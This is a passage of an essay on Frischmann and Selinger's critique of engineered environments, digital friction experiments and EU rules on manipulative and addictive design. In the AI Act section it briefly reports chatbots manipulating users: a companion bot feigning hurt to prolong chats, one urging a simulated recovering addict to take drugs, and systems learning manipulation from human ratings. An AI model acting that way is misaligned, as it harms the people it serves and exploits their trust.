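1. People disagree about what makes a life good, and more than one of their answers is justifiable.
2. People need room to try different ways of living, both to follow the answer they have and to find out whether it suits them.
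3. An environment that steers everyone towards a single goal, such as happiness or efficiency, takes that room away.
4. A society that accepts pluralism should therefore limit such steering and build environments that leave people's choices open.

Frischmann and Selinger compare a world run for maximum happiness to an authoritarian state with a compulsory religion. Even a sincere believer could object to such a state, because she may think her faith is true and still not want the government to force it on everyone else. Frischmann and Selinger's pluralism doesn't protect every way of life. They accept moral minimums such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so a slaveholder could not use pluralism to defend slavery.

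The argument rules out even a benevolent Experience Machine n.0, because nobody could live outside it. It also counts against ordinary arrangements, such as a school that gives no credit for exercise unless pupils wear a tracker. It allows adults to plug into Nozick's original machine if they know what they are choosing and other people can stay out. Navigation apps, pension defaults and compulsory schooling are also acceptable, as long as people can still reach different views and act on them.

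In *Utopia?*, Frischmann and Selinger point out that Americans built so much of their country around the car that many can no longer walk or cycle to work. Nobody had to buy a car, but the purchases and the roads together took away that option. Every road and every app makes some ways of life easier than others. Pluralism gives people a reason to care about the ones that are lost, but it doesn't settle how many to keep open or how much to spend on doing so.

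No current platform comes close to engineered determinism. Seven weeks of using X's algorithm, for instance, did not change people's party loyalties. Losing the freedom to be off is a more immediate risk, because employers, schools and friends can make it hard to disconnect even when the technology has little influence on what people believe.

### Are people better off by their own lights?

Billions of people use these services, and most would be upset to lose them. Frischmann and Selinger recount a game in which an "evil, tech-phobic monarch" bans everything made by the five largest technology companies, and agree that the ban might feel like the end of the world. If users are satisfied, it is hard to see why a critic's idea of freedom should count for more than their satisfaction.

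The price people put on a service isn't always a good measure of how much it benefits them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that a typical American Facebook user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. Yet the people they paid to do so reported slightly higher well-being afterwards, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

One reason people stay on a platform may be that leaving alone is unpleasant. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it. The average was $59. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, deactivate it. Much of the $59 was evidently compensation for being left out.

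These are averages, and many people do enjoy TikTok. Search engines and maps might do much better in a similar study. The welfare objection is a good reason not to condemn digital services in general, but it is a weak defence of a service that people keep using mainly because everyone else does.

### Paternalism and nostalgia

Frischmann and Selinger argue that even if most people wanted to build Experience Machine n.0, that would not justify building it. To defenders of individual choice, this sounds like overruling the public. Frischmann and Selinger reply that deferring to people's choices makes sense only if people are capable of choosing, and that it would be wrong for people with that ability to deny it to later generations. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that a person's liberty does not include the right to sell himself into slavery.

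The answer is more convincing for a permanent world with no exit than for an ordinary product whose users care more about convenience than about free will. Frischmann and Selinger find it "hard to fully credit" preferences like these, but someone would then have to decide whose preferences to discount. The freedom to be off is less of a problem because it gives people an option without requiring them to use it.

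Their fondness for paper journals and handwritten notes also invites the charge that they are simply attached to the world they grew up in. Frischmann addressed this in a piece for Stanford CIS (2018) defending Luddism, the refusal of new technology. He wrote that a Luddite need not give up all digital devices, and that people who want the freedom to escape will have to engineer it into their surroundings. Riggio also considers their position far from technophobic.

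They are still sometimes too generous to older tools, as with the university's exercise log. A pluralist has no reason to treat the past as the standard, since many villages, churches and factories left people very little room to live differently, and digital technology has helped some of them escape.

### Whose idea of humanity?

Frischmann and Selinger describe humanity as a set of ideals that each generation inherits and owes to the next. They say people can lose access to what matters about being human without ceasing to be human. The things that matter, in their view, include thinking for oneself, relating to other people and free will.

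The list may depend on who draws it up. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that their view reflects their academic training, their lives in the United States and the privileges of being "white, middle-aged, and financially secure". In a note to the later chapter, they add that powerful groups have often defined humanity in ways that excluded others. A nurse with two jobs may be glad to let a watch track her exercise, even if a professor might enjoy reflecting on his in a journal.

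They reply that other people may choose different capabilities to protect, and that their approach leaves room for different cultures. The reply is fair, but it also suggests that they don't need a general account of humanity. The argument from pluralism requires only that people differ about how to live and need room to differ, and the nurse could accept that as readily as the professor.

A related objection is that nobody's preferences were ever free of influence. Frischmann and Selinger agree, and accept that earlier generations taught people to dislike the idea of the machine. They say this doesn't undermine their inquiry, but they hardly explain why. Their definition of free will is a better reply, because it concerns what people can do with their preferences, wherever those came from.

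A woman whose parents raised her in a strict church may later meet unbelievers, read their books, and decide to leave or to stay. If software detected her first doubts and changed what she saw until they went away, she would have much less chance to make up her own mind, even if she ended up with exactly the beliefs her parents had taught her.

### When automation makes people freer

Technology makes an independent life possible for many disabled people. In *Utopia?*, Frischmann and Selinger write that canes, wheelchairs and artificial limbs can expand a person's sense of agency, especially when society pays for them and makes places accessible. They draw on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that a blind person skilled with a cane experiences it as an extension of the body. By contrast, they think that letting Pfeiffer's leg electrodes control a person's walking treats the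 body as an obstacle.

Whether a device reduces a person's freedom depends on who is using it. Electrodes that moved a paralysed woman's legs towards a place she had chosen would give her more freedom, even if she read her email on the way. So effort is not valuable in itself, which weakens some of Frischmann and Selinger's arguments against handing tasks to machines. It matters more whether the person chose the destination and what she could do without the device.

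People who rely on a device may also care more about keeping it working than about being able to turn it off. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 that the American company Second Sight had stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to more than 350 blind people. If an implant failed, its owner might be unable to get it repaired. For these users, freedom from other people's control would have meant guaranteed repairs and spare parts.

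### What reviewers made of the argument

Reviewers of *Re-Engineering Humanity* largely accepted that people are losing autonomy. Nancy Kim, a law professor who writes about online contracts, found the chapter on the "I agree" button compelling. In her 2019 Jotwell review, she stressed that the harm Frischmann and Selinger describe does not depend on whether the terms are fair. Frischmann and Selinger thank both Kim and Freidenfelds in the book's acknowledgements, so neither reviewer was a complete outsider.

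Riggio also accepted that people lose autonomy, but thought the book left too much to the reader's intuitions. For example, the book assumes that the leg electrodes are absurd. Riggio wanted an explanation of what is wrong with giving up freedom willingly, a question he traces back to the philosopher Spinoza.

In a review published by LSE, the political theorist Ignas Kalpokas wrote that the claims in Frischmann and Selinger's book seem alarmist at first but that its examples support them well. He thought readers could reasonably disagree about whether the book was too alarmist, but he leaned towards thinking it was not. His main complaint was that Frischmann and Selinger call for a "new humanism" to restore dignity and autonomy but describe it only in very abstract terms. He suggested that posthumanist writers, who question whether a firm line separates people from their technology, might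 offer better strategies.

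## Which design changes would leave people freer?

Kalpokas has a point about the abstract "new humanism", but the book's last chapter also makes practical proposals. Most would restore a little of the delay and effort that engineers have spent decades removing.

### Costs, seams, gaps and noise

Friction here means a delay, effort or prompt that gives a person a chance to think before acting. Frischmann explained why people need it in an interview with The Economist, *Is Technology Re-Engineering Humanity?* (2019). He said machines should run without friction because people have already set the machines' goals, whereas people have to work out their own goals and need chances to stop and second-guess themselves.

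One proposal is to deliberately keep some transaction costs, meaning the time and trouble of making a deal, so that people again have a chance to think before they commit. A shopper who has to find her bank card and type in its number, rather than order with one click, has time to decide that she doesn't want the shoes.

Another change is to leave visible "seams", or boundaries, between systems and between stages of an activity. The bottom of a web page is a seam, which endless scrolling removes. A permission prompt before a television links to its owner's phone is another. Seams help people notice that they are moving from one setting to another and decide whether to go on. They also give a family, school or regulator a place to set rules.

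Frischmann and Selinger want smart systems separated by gaps that data and control can't cross, much as an "air-gapped" computer has no connection to any network. If a school's activity watches can't send data to an insurer, a child's lazy week has no consequences outside the school. If the city's traffic system can't steer private cars, it can't divert the parent driving to the football match. Frischmann and Selinger draw on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues in *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012) that people develop through play and experiment, in the spaces that systems leave incomplete. Gaps let people behave differently in different places without all of it going into one record.

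The last proposal is to leave room for obfuscation, the practice of adding false or confusing data to hide the real data. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum wrote a guide to it, *Obfuscation* (2015). TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped create, sends random search queries along with the user's own. People can then follow their curiosity about an illness or an unfamiliar religion without the search company drawing firm conclusions about them. However, a company may learn to filter out the false data.

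The proposals interfere with different parts of control. Obfuscation makes the company's observations less reliable, gaps between systems stop it from carrying data and adjustments from one to another, and transaction costs and seams make the adjustments less likely to work.

### Speed bumps and checkpoints

Frischmann has since developed the idea of friction with Susan Benesch, who studies dangerous speech. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) uses the speed bump as its model. Drivers slow down because hitting a bump at speed is unpleasant and may damage the car. Research in many countries has found that bumps reduce pedestrian injuries and deaths. But nobody wants them on every road, and Frischmann and Benesch accept that too much friction would probably bring the digital economy to a halt.

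They suggest asking six things about any piece of friction: what burden it imposes, how it affects the people who meet it, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies and who decides. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots, makes the visitor complete a short task. Its purpose is security, and the site's owner decides whether to use it. The answers show that similar delays can serve different purposes. A speed bump or a short pause before posting lets everyone continue, while a sobriety checkpoint or a password stops anyone who fails the check.

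The form of the friction also matters. Frischmann and Benesch cite security research in which passive warnings, such as a change of colour in the browser, could fail to protect people, but warnings that interrupted them and made them choose did help.

### A contract screen that asks a question

According to Riggio, the book proposes three changes to online contracts. Companies would slow down the process of agreeing. A general agreement about mutual obligations would replace separate contracts with each app. Contracts could no longer benefit third parties, such as firms that buy users' data. Riggio thinks this last change would outlaw data mining and make the business models of Google and Facebook effectively illegal. He complains that the book gives such radical ideas only a few pages.

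Frischmann has worked out the speed bumps in much more detail. In *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025), he and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi propose abolishing one-click contracts. They argue that the law should require "demonstrably informed consent", meaning that a company would need reliable evidence that customers understood the important terms. Software would teach customers those terms, confirm that they understood them and keep a record.

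Contract law largely expects customers to read what they sign. Frischmann and Vardi consider this duty unfair online because companies have engineered pages that people won't read. In a January 2026 review for Jotwell, Nancy Kim explains that they would instead give companies a duty to teach.

Suppose a fitness app redesigned its sign-up page, which had a button and a link to 5,000 words of terms. The new page describes three terms in 80 words: the app sells location data to advertisers, the subscription renews every month, and customers must take disputes to a private arbitrator. The "agree" button stays grey until the customer picks the right answer, out of three, to a question such as who may receive her location. If she gets it wrong, the page shows the explanation again, followed by a question about another term.

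The 80 words take 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and the question might take 10 more. Someone who sees ten such pages a week would spend five minutes a week on them, or a little over four hours a year. Reading ten full contracts would take nearly three and a half hours a week.

Some customers will answer correctly by guessing. If 60 per cent understand the terms and the rest guess, about 73 per cent will answer correctly the first time, and 18 per cent of those will have guessed. A second question would reduce that share to about 7 per cent and take another 10 seconds. Either version gives much better evidence of understanding than a click, since most of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's students clicked without noticing the clause about their first-born child.

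The new page would also change what companies put in their contracts. If each important clause needed its own explanation, adding a clause would delay every customer and drive some away, so companies would have a reason to drop some. Kim makes a similar point about the duty to teach. Customers might benefit more from the removal of those clauses than from learning about the ones that remained.

Someone other than the company would have to decide which terms are important, because the company might choose to test customers on trivial details such as its opening hours. A customer who understands that an app will sell her location may also still need the app for work. The screen wouldn't give her any power to bargain over the terms, so the book's other two proposals would still matter.

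### Trials of friction

Several companies have tried adding friction. In 2020 Twitter began showing a prompt to people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened, asking if they wanted to read it first. It reported that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before sharing it rose by 33 per cent. Twitter did not say how long these increases lasted.

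A randomised trial on the same platform provides better evidence. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico describe a prompt that appeared when software classified a draft reply as offensive. People revised 22 per cent of these replies, cancelled 9 per cent and sent the rest unchanged. Users who received prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than the control group, partly because they wrote fewer of them after being prompted.

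Another of Twitter's experiments went less well. Before the 2020 American election, Twitter encouraged people to add a comment whenever they shared a post. Sharing fell by 20 per cent, but 45 per cent of the extra comments were only one word long, and Twitter dropped the change in December. People had slowed down without thinking much more. Similarly, in a 2025 simulation of social networks published in *npj Complexity*, Laura Jahn and colleagues found that friction alone reduced sharing, but the quality of shared posts improved only when the friction also taught users something, for instance through a short quiz.

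Limits on forwarding can slow the spread of messages even when people do not stop to think. In April 2020 WhatsApp began letting people forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already passed through a long chain of forwards. The company reported a 70 per cent fall in the number of such messages. In an earlier study of WhatsApp's limits, Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) concluded that the limits could greatly delay a false story but would not stop one that was popular enough. A delay is still useful if it gives fact-checkers time to respond.

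Pauses before an app opens seem to work well for people who want them. An app called one sec makes users wait and take a breath before opening an app such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to open it. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 one sec users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app they had chosen to restrict, and by the end they were making 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, the two changes would reduce actual openings by more than half. In a separate experiment, the chance to back out helped most and the delay also helped, but a message inviting reflection made little difference. The six-week study had no control group, however, and Riedel developed the app.

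Time limits have produced very different results. Internal TikTok documents, which NPR reported on in 2024 after Kentucky sued the company, show that a 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Teenagers could enter a passcode to continue. The self-imposed limits that Allcott et al. tested reduced use far more, and the effect persisted over 12 weeks. Many of those users had chosen limits that were hard to override.

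Stronger measures are harder to keep up. In a trial that Noah Castelo and colleagues published in 2025, 467 people agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls and texts. On average, their attention, mental health and well-being improved. But only about a quarter kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days.

### Ranking for something other than engagement

Adding friction slows people's responses to a feed but doesn't change what its software ranks for. Designers could change that ranking goal directly.

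A company could rank posts by what users say they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this idea in an audit of Twitter, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. About 800 people rated posts from their algorithmic feeds and from a chronological alternative. They did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers then used these ratings to build a third feed, which contained fewer angry and hostile posts. It may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to rate posts from their own side more highly.

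"Bridging" systems try to avoid this by favouring material that people approve of across political divides. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. In simplified form, the software explains each rating as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

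It estimates these quantities from the ratings themselves, without asking raters about their politics. X normally shows a note when its helpfulness score reaches about 0.4. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, and two equally large camps of raters have leanings of +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the note's leaning explains the whole difference, and its helpfulness score is 0. If both camps rate it 1, there is no difference for leaning to explain and the score is 0.5, so the note appears. More votes from one camp therefore won't get a note shown if only that camp likes it.

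Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that after a Community Note appeared on a post, the post received 46 per cent fewer reposts and 44 per cent fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Over a post's lifetime the reductions were only about 12 and 13 per cent, because notes tend to arrive after most people have seen the post. Most proposed notes also never appear, because people with opposing views must first agree on them. In 2025 X began testing a similar method to find posts that people with opposing views both liked, which is closer to ranking a whole feed.

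Both approaches let the company set the goal. A third option is to let users choose who ranks the posts they see. Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public in 2024, lets anyone build a feed and share it, and people have made tens of thousands of them. A feed might show only posts about birds, or posts from friends who rarely write. A user can switch feeds without losing her contacts, which makes it much easier to leave a bad one. Bluesky shows that third-party ranking is technically possible at scale, but its users chose an unusual network, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how other people would feel. A third party may also want engagement for its own reasons, or learn more about a user than she expected.

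Finally, a platform can offer a feed without profiling, which uses no record of what the person has done before. European law already requires the largest platforms to provide one. The simplest version is a chronological feed. In the 2020 experiments with Meta, moving people to one reduced their time on Facebook by roughly a fifth and on Instagram by roughly a tenth, though some of them spent more time on other apps. They may have found the feed duller or felt less compelled to keep scrolling, and it's impossible to tell which from usage time alone. Chronological feeds also favour whoever posts most often.

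The loss from removing personalisation is easier to interpret in online shopping. When Tianshu Sun and colleagues stopped using personal data to recommend products to some of Alibaba's customers, clicks on the recommendations fell by about three-quarters. A shopper looking for a coat probably welcomes some profiling. Letting people choose between personalised and plain feeds is therefore more valuable than requiring everyone to use the plain one.

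### Objections to friction

Companies often use friction to manipulate people, for example by making subscriptions hard to cancel. Frischmann and Benesch describe the iPhone's location settings, where turning tracking on took one touch of a green button, while turning it off brought up a warning and required a second touch, on red text. Their questions about purpose and who decides help separate such cases from a pause that serves the user. But a company may give a flattering answer about its purpose, so it is better to look at results. In the documents from the Kentucky case, TikTok judged its time-limit tool partly by whether it improved public trust in the company, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent.

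Friction also burdens some people more than others. A speed bump is worse for a driver with poor shock absorbers, and it slows ambulances. CAPTCHAs can shut out people with visual or cognitive disabilities. A courier who signs up with several delivery firms might spend 15 minutes in a week on 30 of the new contract screens, and that time matters more to her than to someone on a salary. The best response is to use less friction. If the law recognised a standard set of fair terms, companies that used it could skip the test, and only unusual terms would need a question. If eight in ten contracts qualified, the courier's 15 minutes would fall to three.

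Riggio expects users to resist anything that slows them down, and he notes that workarounds spread quickly. The one-word comments on Twitter and the abandoned internet blocks support him. When friction is meant to help the user herself, letting her switch it off is part of the aim, and the one sec study suggests that some people will leave it on. Contracts are different because a court could refuse to enforce one without evidence that the customer understood it, which would give the company a reason to stop her from skipping the friction. Even then, she could ask an AI agent to answer the question for her. Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* reports that Frischmann now also argues for friction in AI systems themselves, but a pause in one assistant won't help if another will proceed without one.

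Companies worry most that such changes will reduce revenue, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and had shown fewer of them. People then opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version without this effect. Yet in 2022 Meta's analysts reported that sending fewer notifications had reduced Facebook use at first, but over a year both use and satisfaction rose. *Positive Friction for Responsible Digital Lending*, a report on mobile credit, found early signs that well-placed friction lowered lenders' cost of acquiring customers and improved loan performance, though it calls for more research.

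Some friction will still cost companies money in the long run, because it reduces revenue from purchases and viewing that people would avoid if they stopped to think. Frischmann and Benesch argue that anyone who objects to this cost should measure it and compare it with the social benefits, as a town would before removing a speed bump. A company has little reason to make that comparison on its own, particularly if its competitors keep their feeds frictionless. Whether an American government could require all of them to add friction depends partly on the First Amendment.

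## How does European law treat manipulative and addictive design?

Constitutional limits on regulating design are looser in Europe. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression but allows proportionate restrictions in the public interest. Since 2005, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited misleading and aggressive selling, both online and in shops. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 added duties for online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024 banned some manipulative uses of artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws and directly enforces the strictest parts of the DSA.

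### Deceptive interfaces and recommender systems

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. Online platforms include social networks, marketplaces and app stores, though the article exempts small firms. A regulator has to show that the interface affects users' decisions in one of these ways, but not that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. The DSA lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: giving one option more prominence, asking again after a user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

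The article has a large gap because it excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers. Privacy law therefore governs most deceptive consent requests, and consumer law governs a false countdown clock in a shop.

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), fining X €120 million for three breaches. One concerned the blue tick beside some accounts. Twitter had given the tick to people whose identity it had checked, but X sold it to anyone who paid. The Commission concluded that this deceived users about whether accounts were genuine. A more accurate label would presumably have solved that problem.

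Article 27 is also about information, and requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the screen where the posts appear. A regulator can prove a breach by comparing the explanation with the system or by showing that the switch is missing. The article does not restrict what a ranking is for, so X could comply while giving any weight it liked to a reply or a report. Hardly anyone opens the terms that contain the explanation.

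Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. To prove a breach, a regulator only has to show that no such version exists. But platforms can still make the profiled feed the default.

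Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled that this was a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to remember users' choices. Meta said it would appeal. The court relied on Article 25 of the Digital Services Act as well as Article 38, because a right to leave the profiled feed has little effect if users have to exercise it every time they open the app.

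### The cases against TikTok and Meta

Articles 34 and 35 give the Commission more power over design. At least once a year, a very large platform must assess the serious risks from the design, functioning or use of its service, including risks to children and to people's physical and mental well-being. It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, such as changing its interface or its recommender system. The articles do not mention addiction, but the DSA's preamble refers to interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions".

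The Commission can establish a breach by showing that a company's assessment overlooked a serious risk or that its measures did too little to reduce it. The Commission doesn't have to show that the platform deceived anyone or that a particular teenager became ill. The company can reply that stronger measures would be disproportionate.

The Commission first used these powers against addictive design in 2024. TikTok Lite, a version of the app available in France and Spain, let people earn points by watching videos and inviting friends, then exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. TikTok withdrew the scheme and made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU. In February 2026 the Commission opened a similar case against the online retailer Shein. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes that case as focused partly on points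 and other rewards for activity.

Earlier that month, the Commission had announced preliminary findings against TikTok's main app. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) lists the features the Commission named: infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The Commission reasoned that a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts people on "autopilot". It thought TikTok had overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

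The Commission also found that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. TikTok's own figures show that its 60-minute prompt hardly reduced teenagers' use, which supports the finding about time limits. The Commission wanted TikTok to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adapting the recommender system and introducing effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

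On 10 July 2026 the Commission announced a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. It believed that some of their design features encouraged addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reported that the Commission wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion.

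Preliminary findings do not bind either company. Each can examine the Commission's evidence, reply in writing and offer changes, and the Commission can still drop the case. The Commission's hardest task may be to link compulsive use to particular features. Economists have paid Americans to use their phones less, but that experiment didn't change infinite scroll or autoplay, so it can't show how much of the habit they found comes from those features. A platform could find out by removing one feature at a time for randomly chosen users and following them for several months.

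The Commission's argument applies even when users are not deceived. A teenager may understand how autoplay works and still stay up until two in the morning, so better information would not solve her problem.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, has the most demanding test. To show that an AI system breaks its rule on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

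1. The system uses subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People consequently take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion chatbot that keeps someone talking by pretending to be hurt could well meet the first three conditions. But ten extra minutes of conversation is hardly significant harm, so a regulator would probably need evidence of how months of such conversations affected people. The case would be much easier to make if a chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs, as one did with a simulated user in Williams and Carroll's experiment.

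The ban covers effects as well as objectives, so despite the word "purposefully", it can apply to a developer whose system learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. In its 2025 guidelines on the article, the Commission accepts that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings of its answers.

A separate rule in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The regulator must still prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not have to prove that the system used a hidden or deceptive technique. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

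Both rules could apply to a recommender system, which usually counts legally as an AI system. But they are better suited to cases where a few people suffer serious harm than to those where millions of people each lose half an hour a day.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Apple, Google and TikTok argued against new laws in a public consultation, telling the Commission that EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Some scholars agree that the law already prohibits a good deal. In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira argue that the EU should treat interfaces as unlawful if they use behavioural data and people's psychological tendencies to keep them online for longer. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, adds in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that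 such designs may breach the GDPR, for example by undermining consent or collecting more data than a service needs.

But unlawful practices can still be common. In 2022, when the directive against unfair practices was 17 years old, a Commission study found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps, according to *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a press release from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC).

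On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing that directive with the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas each country has to write a directive into its own law. The Commission says in the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that central enforcement requires this change. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the Act's title a misnomer because the proposal also covers ordinary shops.

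Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would apply to every trader with an online interface, which would close the gap in the older rule. A regulator would need to prove only that the interface was likely to have one of these effects.

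"Economic behaviour" can include more than buying things. Sibony and her co-authors point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which confirms an existing interpretation of the directive. A design that keeps someone watching free videos could therefore break the rule even if they spend no money.

An annex to the proposal lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal. They include fake notifications, false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would have to prove only that a company used one of these designs, not how it affected people. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over this power, because under the EU treaties only legislators may change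 the essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and want it extended to the non-digital practices on the blacklist.

In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Member states would still set their own maximum fines for such cases, at no less than 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, with €5 billion from those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €6 billion, while a national maximum could be as low as €200 million. The Commission's new role also depends on a companion proposal to reform consumer law enforcement, which *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) describes separately from the Digital Fairness Act.

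None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions and can amend the text. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time to redesign so many interfaces.

The Commission is also working on rules for children, including the EU KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* on plans to keep children under 13 off social media and to make companies provide safe platforms for older minors. The Digital Fairness Act leaves the question of how to check users' ages to the KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts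 that create legal duties.

### Should addictive features be off by default?

Article 17, the most disputed rule in the draft Digital Fairness Act, covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rule would apply if a company had reasonably foreseen this effect, even if it had not designed the feature for that purpose. Reports on the draft, including 张's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026, in Chinese), also list notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep someone talking. The last category could include the companion apps that use emotional appeals to stop people leaving.

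For adults, the article mainly requires companies to offer a way to turn these features off. The Commission also considered requiring companies to disable them by default for everyone. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says the Commission rejected this option partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, thinks the Commission has left too much of the work to users. People may enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. In the consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. The figure doesn't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and it excludes anyone who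 opposed action. EDRi had already asked, in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

The Commission's point about enjoyment has some merit, because plenty of people like autoplay. Its point about business models is weaker, because the rule is partly meant to stop companies from making money when people watch videos they hadn't meant to watch. The Commission has also accepted default-off settings elsewhere. Its 2025 guidelines under the DSA recommend turning off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default for children.

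The effect of a default setting depends largely on who has a reason to help users change it, and a company that profits from a feature has more reason to help them turn it on than off. As an invented example, suppose 100 people use a video app and 30 of them would rather not have autoplay. If it is on by default and only one in five of those 30 finds the switch, 24 people keep a feature they don't want. If it is off by default, the 70 who like it have to turn it on. The company would have reason to show them how, so perhaps 63 do and seven go without. It would also persuade some of the 30 to turn autoplay on.

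Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, in which companies make the controls tiresome, users blame the EU, and politicians then weaken the rules. EU law already requires consent before most tracking, so tracking cookies are in effect off by default, and companies show banners to get people to turn them on. Her own opt-in proposal could produce the same kind of pop-up for autoplay. The blacklist's ban on repeated requests would limit the nuisance. Legislators could also require apps to respect a single setting on the user's phone, similar to the browser setting researchers have proposed for cookies.

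She also warns that some features covered by Article 17 might break the general ban on manipulative interfaces, and that a company could argue that its off switch makes them lawful. She wants the text to rule out that argument. The proposal does not settle the matter clearly, and without an amendment the courts might have to.

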